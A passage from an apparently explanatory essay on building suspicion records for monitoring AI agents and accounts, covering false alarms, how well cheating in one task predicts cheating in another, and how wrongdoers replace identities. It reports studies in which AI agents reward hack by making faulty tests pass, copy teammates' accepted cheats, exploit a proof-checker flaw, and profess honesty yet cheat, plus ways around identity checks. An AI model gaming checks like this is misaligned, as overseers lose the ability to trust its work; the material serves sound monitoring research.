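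Timing matters because agents often prepare actions that happen later. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41 of its authority, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it and requires a new decision. Otherwise the agent could keep using permissions it had lost.

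A list of separate permissions also contains information that a single trust score can't. For example, one agent may be allowed to make large trades with approval and another to make small trades without it, so neither has more authority overall.

The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not how much suspicion should be enough to remove each permission. Somebody would still have to decide that for each kind of evidence and correctly record which permissions depend on it.

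### The costs of more records

Each additional record adds another chance of a false alarm. If five records each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is up to 5%. The monitor can compensate by raising each record's threshold from 10 to about 11.6, as it would when trying five groups of sessions. This delays detection a little, but that seems acceptable for four extra records.

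A monitor can also wait until different kinds of evidence agree. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, using a simulated organisation with eight malicious insiders. Their basic system wrongly confirmed 33.7 cases per run. Adding signals about people's intentions and communications improved detection overall but raised the number of wrongly confirmed cases to 49.3. Requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming a case reduced it to 0.2, though confirmation took longer. The researchers designed the simulated insiders themselves, and a real insider might leave only one kind of evidence, so such a rule is a better basis for severe penalties than for deciding whom to watch.

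Double counting is harder to notice. In the original log, Dana had nine points and the customer database had eight. Events 3 and 4 are on both records and account for five points, so the two records contain 12 points of evidence, not 17. An analyst who saw both alarms might miss the overlap and think that they confirmed each other. Google's product can produce the same overlap because by default it gives a detection's score to every user and computer involved, though whoever writes the detection rule can choose to score just one of them. A monitor that keeps overlapping records should store a list of events with each total, so reviewers can remove the duplicates before they compare records.

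The opposite error is to leave one person's evidence under several names. Google's product is meant to prevent this by moving all of a person's points to the most reliable identifier available, such as a Windows ID rather than an email address.

Finally, decisions based on groups are difficult to explain to the people they affect. Cao and colleagues' system can at least identify the page or internet address that a group of accounts had in common, but a cluster of embeddings has no such label. In Brown and colleagues' monitor, the language model has to consider whether the evidence comes from one session or several, but it outputs only a score and a decision to allow or deny. The clusters also change as new requests join them, and sometimes merge, so the group that led to a refusal may no longer exist when the user complains. The company could save the evidence at the time of each decision,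 but most of it would come from other people's conversations, which the company couldn't show to the user. Linking those people's accounts also intrudes on their privacy.

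## Does misbehaviour in one setting predict it in another?

A monitor that keeps several records still has to determine how much an event in one setting should count in another. Suppose a reviewer confirms that the shared coding agent cheated while fixing Dana's login page. That is a reason to distrust the agent's work on the sales report only if agents that cheat at one task tend to cheat at others.

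Suppose agents break the rules in a share *p* of tasks, and violations in any two of an agent's tasks have a correlation of *ρ*. After one confirmed violation, the chance of a violation in another of that agent's tasks is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). The table uses *p* = 2%, and its last column shows the chance after an alert that is right one time in ten.

| Correlation between tasks | After a confirmed violation | After a weak alert |
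|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 31.4% | 4.4% |

When violations are rare, even a correlation of 0.05 between settings means that a violation in one more than triples the chance of a violation in the other. But most of a monitor's evidence is weak, and a weak alert in one setting only about doubles that chance, even with a correlation of 0.3. If there is no correlation, keeping one record across tasks only lets false alarms from one task raise suspicion in another.

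An agent that misbehaves in one task can carry that behaviour into the next, which is a reason to keep records on individual agents. Misbehaviour can also spread between agents that read each other's work, so there is reason to keep records on groups of agents or on whatever they share.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested both in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, predictions and analysis before running them. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

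Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

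Labelling cheats as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A monitor that catches a cheat should therefore also check the agents that have seen it.

Vaid tested carry-over by giving agents a second problem with an empty shared file. When both problems came in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. In that case, 39% of fresh agents cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if the first file had been empty. With 168 agents in each group, that gap could easily be chance.

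The habit seems to have persisted mostly in the conversation. A record on the session would cover this carry-over, and a longer record on the agent would add little unless the agent's memory preserved much more than those notes did. The experiments don't quite measure the correlation a monitor needs, because they compare agents by what they had seen, not by whether they had cheated. Both experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the "new" task was another programming problem with a faulty test, so carry-over to a different kind of task, such as writing a sales report, could be much weaker.

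### How far cheating spreads

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

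An agent with a cheating neighbour would score about 3.7 points higher for suspicion than an agent with none, which is more than a typical alert would add. Yet more than half of the agents with a cheating neighbour stayed honest. A group's record is therefore useful for deciding which agents to inspect, but it is a poor reason to restrict them all. Restricting the shared file might do more good. The same might have been true of the message board that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

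Even spread depended on the task, though. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

Cheating can also pass from one model to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave the code these models wrote to fourteen other models as examples. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 85% of its submissions and another type in 19%. The later Claude Opus 5 copied them in 17% and 12%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 copied each in less than 1%.

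This is nearly the reverse of Vaid's result, in which the OpenAI models copied cheats and Claude didn't. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, and both differences seem to matter a great deal. A record on "Claude" or "GPT" in general would therefore be too coarse to be much use. Hu and colleagues also point out that some models may have been unable to reproduce the cheat, so low copying isn't always a sign of honesty.

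### What models learn from cheating in training

Much of the evidence on habits that all copies of a model share involves reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat in coding environments also misbehaved in some evaluations by pretending to share its developers' aims or acting in ways that resembled sabotage.

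Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, found that a model learned to break stated limits even though doing so earned more than any permitted approach in only a quarter of its training tasks. On one type of task, the trained model broke the limit profitably in 97.9% of attempts. The violations also transferred to new tasks and scenarios.

Good conduct can carry over too. When Shen penalised violations during training, the share of unfamiliar tasks that the model completed without breaking a rule rose from 53% to 89%. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), training on beneficial traits improved results on 44 of 53 separate alignment evaluations, which covered behaviour such as deception and cheating. These findings support keeping a record for each model version, because training can change behaviour in many settings at once.

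But the habit may appear only under certain conditions. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models on harmless money tasks that displayed a payoff, such as an account balance. The models then pursued displayed payoffs in unfamiliar types of task. When a dashboard rewarded unsafe actions, they gave up safe actions that they otherwise always took. They acted safely again when the researchers hid the display.

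Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern with stranger triggers. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave harmful or hostile answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead. In another experiment, they used training data that mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were bad, but 22.3% were bad when the instructions asked for answers formatted as code.

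Suppose 1% of such a model's requests use that format. Those requests would add only about 0.2 percentage points to its overall rate of bad answers, so someone tracking only the overall rate could easily miss the fault. Tracking the answers in that format separately, across all users, would reveal that more than one in five was bad. In this case it is useful to attach suspicion to the combination of a model and a type of request, which covers many users but few settings.

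These experiments were deliberately simple, but the same thing may happen in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misconduct confined to certain contexts in a model they had trained further to improve its behaviour.

### The same model in different tasks

Claude Opus 5.5's honesty on programming tasks did not carry over to mathematical proofs. It never cheated on Vaid's programming problems, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. It also never cheated in 120 attempts at coding tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026). But in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it cheated in 62% of attempts when asked to prove difficult mathematical conjectures independently.

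Phan and colleagues tested nine agents on ten types of work. Most of the tasks contained a clue to something that an honest worker would leave alone, such as another candidate's story in a writing test. Finding the clue didn't count as cheating, but trying to use what it led to generally did. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which five of the agents cheated. (For software repair, it is the percentage of distinct tasks.)

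| Agent | Mathematics | Creative writing | Client reports | Board games | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 15 |

GPT-6 Sol would rank with Claude Opus 5.5 if we looked only at software repairs, although GPT-6 Sol cheated in every writing task. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have a clean record if only board games were counted.

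In the full results, excluding flattery, which is scored differently from the other nine categories, differences between agents account for about 37% of the variation in cheating rates, and differences between types of work for about 24%. The remaining 39% comes from particular combinations of agent and work, along with some chance. After adjusting for how common cheating is in each type of work, an agent's rates in two types have a correlation of about 0.4. That figure is very uncertain because there are only nine agents, but it suggests that a model's record in one type of work helps predict its record in others, though the predictions will often be badly wrong.

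Thaman found much more consistency. Thirteen older models worked on four types of task: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records. Ranked by how often they cheated, the models came in the same order on all four, apart from ties. The order ran from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which cheated on about 14% of them. The results were probably more consistent because Thaman's tasks were much more alike than those of Phan and colleagues. Thaman's were all long technical jobs with similar shortcuts, while Phan and colleagues used tasks as different as a board game and a client report.

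Even there, the cheating rate varied. Harder versions of the tasks raised it from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. Closing off shortcuts and checking the work more strictly reduced the average across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%. A monitor that ignored these differences could mistake an increase caused by harder tasks for a change in the agent.

### What one sentence can change

The strongest evidence that situations matter comes from comparisons that keep the model and the task the same. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the instructions told agents to follow a written specification but also said that the work would be accepted once every test passed. Passing every test required breaking the specification, and five of seven models cheated in 65% to 100% of attempts. When the researchers added guidance that the specification took priority and that agents should report any conflict, none of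 the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

If a company had deployed those agents with the original instructions, its monitor could have recorded hundreds of violations across many instances. Those violations would have been good evidence about that deployment, but the company could have fixed the problem by editing the instructions. Recording the violations against the model would have cast suspicion on agents at other companies whose instructions were already clear.

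Phan and colleagues also found that instructions had large effects, but these varied by model. A reminder to solve the problem independently reduced GPT-6 Astra's average score from 47% to 4%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80%. The software around the model also mattered. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of attempts on average with Meta's own agent software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative. In creative writing, it never cheated with Meta's software and always did with the alternative.

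These results support keeping records for each configured deployment, because a model's clean history with one set of tools may be very weak evidence of how it will behave with another.

A model's answers about what it would do are even less useful for predicting misbehaviour. Ozer and Nti asked the models to choose between an honest option and a shortcut in hypothetical dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option in all 200, then cheated in 86% of the coding tasks. A monitor shouldn't lower an agent's suspicion score for giving good answers about ethics.

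### A hundred copies of one model

A model's average cheating rates don't show whether some copies of it are more prone to cheat than others. If GPT-6 Astra cheats in 90% of mathematics tasks and 25% of board games, the copies that cheat at board games may be no more likely than the rest to cheat at mathematics. A record of each copy's behaviour is useful only if it predicts that copy's misbehaviour better than the model's average does.

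A case study from Google DeepMind comes closer to answering this question. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents could exchange messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs, and they were told not to cheat.

The agents had solved 37 of the problems when one of them discovered a flaw in the proof checker. Within half an hour, they had used it to get fraudulent proofs accepted for the other 34. The library stored fraudulent proofs alongside real ones, so agents who went there to learn good technique found the cheat instead.

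Nine of the agents exploited the flaw readily, and another five refused at first but later joined in. Twenty-four objected, by warning others, complaining to the organisers or boycotting the exercise. The other 62 never noticed the flaw, so we can't tell what they would have done. It makes more sense to look at the 38 who did notice, of whom 37% cheated and 63% objected.

A single record for all 100 copies would have put the objectors under the same suspicion as the cheats. Separate records could still have wrongly flagged an objector if the monitor looked only for signs of the exploit, because one objector tested the flaw to confirm that it worked, then declined to use it and warned the others. Complaints from agents could have helped a monitor tell the two groups apart, but nobody was watching the address they went to during the run.

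The copies may have behaved differently because their circumstances differed. Each had its own mathematical persona, and they didn't all find the same things in the library. Some of the late joiners changed their minds after seeing others go unpunished, and one decided that the threat to reject cheats' work was probably a bluff. A clean record from the first hour would not have reliably predicted what the late joiners did next.

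A record on the model would still have helped predict how the next hundred copies would behave, particularly since the behaviour appeared again in independent runs. Records on individual copies were better for deciding which copies to stop. Whether to keep a copy's record after the run depends on whether the same 14 agents would cheat again on new problems, which the case study can't show. Cheating again might have been easier for at least the agent that found the flaw, because it saved the flaw in its memory for future runs.

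### How to measure it in real traffic

Most of this evidence comes from tests designed to tempt agents. Vaid notes that nobody has established how often cheating starts in deployed groups of agents, and Ozer and Nti call for research on real agent logs. An AI provider could use its own traffic to measure the correlation between confirmed violations in different tasks.

The provider would have to choose tasks at random, not from its alerts, and the reviewers should not know the agent's history. If reviewers looked harder at agents already under suspicion, they would find more violations by those agents, and misconduct would seem more persistent than it is. For each confirmed violation, they would then check other tasks by the same instance, another instance in the same deployment, and the same model in a different deployment. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate how a provider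 could use the results.

| Who did the second task | Chance of a violation | Points added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent | 1% | – |
| Same model, different deployment | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| Same deployment, different instance | 6% | 1.4 |
| Same instance | 8% | 0.3 |

The last column converts each increase in the odds into points for a log-likelihood record. With these figures, most of the information comes from knowing the deployment, so the provider should look for faulty instructions or tools before blaming an instance. If the chance instead stayed at 1.5% for other instances in the deployment and rose to 8% for the same instance, the valuable records would be those on instances.

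The provider could also compare results from similar and dissimilar tasks to see how widely a suspicion should apply, and from tasks a day apart and a month apart to see how fast it should decay. Reviewers could check what the same user does with other agents to help tell whether the misbehaviour comes from the agent or the user. They should also note whether two agents had read the same files, because they might otherwise mistake misbehaviour that spread between the agents for a shared disposition.

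The main obstacle is the amount of reviewing. At a violation rate of 1%, 10,000 randomly chosen tasks would contain only about 100 violations. That might be enough to notice a large effect, but telling 8% from 6% would take roughly 2,500 violations, which means reviewing about 250,000 tasks. Language models could do most of the first reading, but people would need to check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged tasks, because a model that repeatedly mistook one company's harmless work for violations would make that company's agents look like repeat offenders.

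## How easily can a wrongdoer get a new identity?

Past misconduct helps a monitor predict future misconduct only if it can recognise whoever was responsible. If Dana reached nine points on Wednesday, Dana could open an account with another email address and start Thursday with none. The old record would still be accurate, but it would describe an account nobody used. Economists and computer scientists worked out the consequences of such fresh starts in the early 2000s, while studying online auctions and file-sharing networks.

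### Why honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community of strangers. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of any name, and newcomers replace the few players who leave each round.

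If names are permanent, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. A player who gains 1 point by cheating loses 2 in the next round.

If players can change names freely, a cheat can take a new one before the next round and be welcomed as a newcomer. The community can prevent this by treating newcomers badly, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues." Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Each time this happens, the newcomer ends up 2 points worse off than in a normal round. If it happens slightly more than half the time, a player who cheats for 1 extra point and starts again under a new name loses more than they gain, on average.

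Once the dues are high enough, almost nobody changes names on purpose, so the dues fall almost entirely on people who have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have earned.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no rule can do much better than ordinary dues. Imposing dues only after a round in which somebody cheated, for example, would help little. People also break the rules by accident, perhaps by pressing the wrong key, and in a large community somebody does so in almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always face dues. To deter cheats from starting again, an established name has to be worth sufficiently more than a new one. Since nobody can tell a returning cheat from a genuine newcomer, the community can achieve this only by treating all newcomers worse. The least wasteful way is to let established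 players take from newcomers, because the established players recover half of what the newcomers lose.

A monitor can start new accounts' suspicion records above zero. If one in 100 new accounts is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 established ones, a new account should start with about 2.3 points. It then needs only 7.7 more to reach a threshold of 10. If the monitor's likelihoods are exact, this raises an honest newcomer's maximum chance of a false alarm from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 2,200. Yet a wrongdoer who divides the work among 100 new accounts can still produce almost 770 points of evidence without an alarm, compared with almost 1,000 before. Starting above zero can therefore greatly increase honest newcomers' risk of false alarms while improving security only slightly, unless accounts are also hard to replace.

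### Why one party can pose as many

A wrongdoer can also use many names at once. In a peer-to-peer network, computers store each other's files without a central operator, and they guard against dishonest members by keeping copies of each file with several members. This precaution is useless if those members are all one wrongdoer using different names. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named the problem after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

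Without a trusted authority, a member can find out whether two names belong to different parties only by testing them itself or by relying on what other members say.

To show that two names belong to different parties, a test has to demand something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But each puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest member's computer, so a party with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 members. The network also has to test everyone at once. Otherwise even the weakest computer can solve a puzzle under one name, then another under a new name, and so on indefinitely.

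Letting existing members vouch for new ones is no safer. If ten members must vouch for each newcomer, a party that has obtained ten names can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even one weak computer can get several names if honest members test newcomers at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, it could get 100 names by approaching 100 separate groups of ten and using a different name with each.

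Douceur concludes that a network can prevent all this only if its members have nearly equal resources and test every name at the same time, which is unrealistic for a large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, found no general solution.

An AI provider is better placed because it controls who gets an account. But it has little direct knowledge of who its customers are, so it relies on phone companies, card issuers and governments to vouch for them. Douceur warned that a change in someone else's system can undermine this kind of check. One storage network in his paper identified its members partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have made those addresses much less useful for identifying them. Phone checks have a similar weakness when numbers are cheap.

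### Fees, bonds and probation

A community can charge an entry fee for each name instead of mistreating newcomers. Friedman and Resnick object that money matters more to some people than to others. In their example, a $100 fee hurts a wealthy player about as much as a $1 fee hurts a poor one. A fee high enough to stop an AI laboratory from opening thousands of accounts would keep out most students.

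A bond burdens honest users less, because it is a deposit that they lose only if an authority decides they broke the rules. Friedman and Resnick point out that many people on the internet distrust such authorities, but an AI provider already decides who has violated its policies and could hold the deposits too. However, after a false positive, an innocent user would lose the deposit as well as the account.

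Traders have mostly relied on probation, which limits what a newcomer can gain by cheating. On eBay, some sellers sent goods to established buyers immediately but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. In online trades of cards for the game *Magic*, the person without a reputation had to send a card first. Neither practice requires anyone to know the newcomer's real name.

Probation also makes established accounts more valuable to steal or buy. A wrongdoer who takes over a five-year-old account skips the waiting period, because its owner already served it. A provider could restart probation when an account's country, payment card and type of work suddenly change, but this would also inconvenience an honest customer who moves abroad for a new job.

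### Thousands of accounts at Anthropic

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 show how little one account can matter. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged about 670 exchanges each. The reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts replaced each account that Anthropic banned, so banning any one of them did not stop the network.

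The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek still shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of one campaign matched MiniMax's published product plans. So opening a new account doesn't give a wrongdoer a new identity if the payment card or the network behind it is the same. Grouping accounts by behaviour works for a similar reason.

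Anthropic, which makes the accusation, competes with the three laboratories and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It describes the evidence only in general terms. The figure of 24,000 presumably leaves out any accounts hidden well enough to escape notice.

Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that Anthropic has misunderstood the reseller networks. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and Qian describes a large open market of "transfer stations", which forward requests from students, professors, hobbyists and software developers. Few of these customers are trying to build a rival model, though the resellers may sell logs of their conversations to people who are. If that's right, a suspicion record on one of these accounts may cover hundreds of strangers, and one on the whole network may cover many thousands.

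Banning accounts in bulk doesn't necessarily stop a campaign either. In September, Anthropic reported that after it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately.

Figures in the same report help in judging probation. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 each. A daily limit on new accounts could have forced it to use many more accounts. But Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. Most working developers would exceed any limit low enough to interfere with Moonshot's requests.

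Blocking specific features for new accounts may be more promising than capping their usage. Distillers often edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making such edits with one of its models. Most honest newcomers probably never need to make these edits, so they lose much less than they would under a strict daily limit. An attacker with a stolen older account may still avoid the restriction.

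### What it costs to replace each key

This table lists the keys from easiest to hardest to replace, though the order of the last two depends on what the wrongdoer wants.

| Key | What a wrongdoer needs to replace it |
|---|---|
| Session | A few seconds |
| Agent instance | Another copy of the same model, instructions and tools |
| Account | An email address, often a phone number and a payment card |
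| Verified organisation | A registered business and a person with an identity document |
| Target resource | Another target that would serve the same purpose |

University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account through a text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, an account from the first supplier costs nearly five times the advertised price.

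A new account can even pay for itself. Qian reports that resellers open accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit and sell access for as little as 10% of the official price. At that rate the credit sells for 50 cents, about twice the average cost of an American phone check. This comparison is rough because a phone check for an AI service may cost more than average and the reseller has other expenses. Willison (2026) also describes resellers who combine access from free trials, stolen cards and other companies' unprotected support chatbots. In Fortune (2026), Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe, describes criminals who open accounts at several AI companies to collect the computing credit. Withholding the credit until a customer has paid a first bill would remove this reward for opening new accounts and only slightly inconvenience honest newcomers.

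An organisation is hard to replace only if someone checks it. Anthropic's September report describes how the operator of a group of dating apps used many throwaway organisations. It also alleges that MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious connection to its owner. A shell company could have a genuine registration number, so a provider would need to investigate who owns it.

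Target resources come last because a thief who wants the invented company's customer names can't get them from another company's database, no matter how many accounts the thief opens. A thief who would accept any company's customer names can switch targets much more easily.

### Checking identity documents

Anthropic began asking some users for identification in April 2026, according to Qian. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The system can require identification when it detects signs that a user is reselling access or working from an unsupported country, and an account that fails the check loses access. Most honest newcomers therefore never have to verify their identity, which partly avoids the problem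 that Friedman and Resnick identified.

Qian describes several ways around such checks. AI can produce convincing identity documents and imitate a face on camera. Human agents also travel to poorer countries and pay people to complete the verification in person. When the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin used iris scans to verify people, a black market offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. Qian relies on desk research and informal conversations, so it isn't clear how often these methods defeat Anthropic's checks. Stolen accounts are a separate problem, because their real owners may already have passed the checks.

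Checking that a document is real also doesn't prevent splitting, so the provider has to stop one person from using the same passport to verify 50 accounts. Friedman and Resnick designed a way to do this without revealing anyone's name to other members of a community. An intermediary gives each person one identifier per community, for life.

They explain the cryptography with carbon paper. Dana writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with a carbon sheet, then signs the outside with Dana's real name. The intermediary checks that Dana hasn't asked before and signs the envelope, and the carbon copies this signature onto the paper inside. Dana now has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. (If Dana uses it immediately, the intermediary may guess whose it is, so it's safer to wait.)

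If several AI providers agreed to count as one community, a user banned by one couldn't start afresh at another. That would help with people who split their work among providers. But it wouldn't stop someone from buying strangers' certificates, and an innocent person would find it very hard to escape an unfair record.

### The price of an account and what it can earn

Identity checks matter if they make an account cost more than a wrongdoer can earn from it before the provider closes it. Banning accounts after half as many requests raises a wrongdoer's costs as much as doubling the price of each account.

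The next table shows how differently a price increase from $0.26 to $30 affects different kinds of misuse. The first figure is the price of the American phone check, and the second is roughly the top price for a Worldcoin scan. Neither is a real price for a usable Claude account.

| Use of the accounts | Number needed | Cost at $0.26 each | Cost at $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling a $5 free credit for 50 cents | 1 | $0.26 | $30 |
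| Dividing a break-in among several accounts | 10 | $2.60 | $300 |
| Distillation on the scale Anthropic reported | 24,000 | $6,240 | $720,000 |

At $30 an account, nobody would open accounts just to resell the free credit. The distillers would pay about 4.5 cents for each of their 16 million exchanges, which a large laboratory could probably afford. The increase would hardly matter to the burglar, since a stolen database can be worth far more than $300.

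A provider can also reduce how much data distillers collect from each account. In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If the cut applies equally to every account, distillers need 10 to 100 times as many accounts to collect the same amount. At $30 an account, each exchange would then cost between 45 cents and $4.50.

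A provider could find out what accounts cost by buying some for its own service, much as the Cambridge researchers tested fake Facebook accounts. It would record the price, how many of the accounts worked and how long they lasted. If the price rose after a new identity check and stayed high, the check would be making misuse more expensive, but if it fell back within a few weeks, the suppliers would have found a way around the check.

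The gain is harder to measure. The resale price of access gives some idea, but Qian notes that resellers can charge less because they use stolen cards, sell their customers' conversations or pass off cheaper models as Claude. Some wrongdoers want one specific thing so badly that no realistic account price would stop them. A company facing them should put more effort into watching their target than into verifying accounts.

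## Who is harmed by false alarms, and how badly?

Every measure described so far, from an identity check to a ban, also affects people who have done nothing wrong. How many it affects depends largely on how rare wrongdoing is.

Suppose a provider monitors a million agents, 100 of which are misbehaving. If the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. Even an agent whose record had exactly 10 points, the threshold used in earlier examples, would still have a 31% chance of being harmless.

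Nobody knows the real base rate, and the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on it. If 1 in 100 agents were misbehaving, nearly half of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Published tests can make monitors look much better than they are because the tests contain far more misconduct than real traffic probably does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in eleven evaluations. One of their own detectors scored an attacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be right. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

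*StepShield* (2026) reports that its best monitor caught 95.4% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were correct in a test where 8.1% of the cases were rogue. If only 1 in 10,000 cases were rogue and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one alert in 500 would be correct.

### One alarm, many people

A false alarm affects more people when suspicion is attached to a whole business instead of a single user. Suppose 1,000 businesses have 50 users each, and every innocent user has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm this month. If the provider suspends only the flagged users, about 500 innocent people lose access. If it suspends a whole business after one alarm, about 395 businesses lose access, with a total of 19,750 users.

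If the provider raises the threshold for businesses until it wrongly suspends only 1% of them, the number of people affected falls back to 500. But each wrongful suspension still cuts off 50 people, most of whom set off no alarm themselves.

Correct alarms harm innocent people too. If 1 in 10,000 users is a wrongdoer, these businesses have five wrongdoers. Suspending the five businesses where they work also cuts off 245 innocent colleagues. An appeal that considers only whether the alarm was right would not help those colleagues.

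### Subscribers who share an internet address

Some of the best evidence of this kind of harm comes from internet addresses. The older address system, still widely used, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the largest ranges went decades ago to organisations mainly in North America and Europe. Internet providers that are short of addresses put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single one, so a website that blocks that address blocks all of them. These subscribers don't choose to share an address and don't know that they do, whereas people who use a VPN, a service that sends their traffic through another computer, generally know that they are using one.

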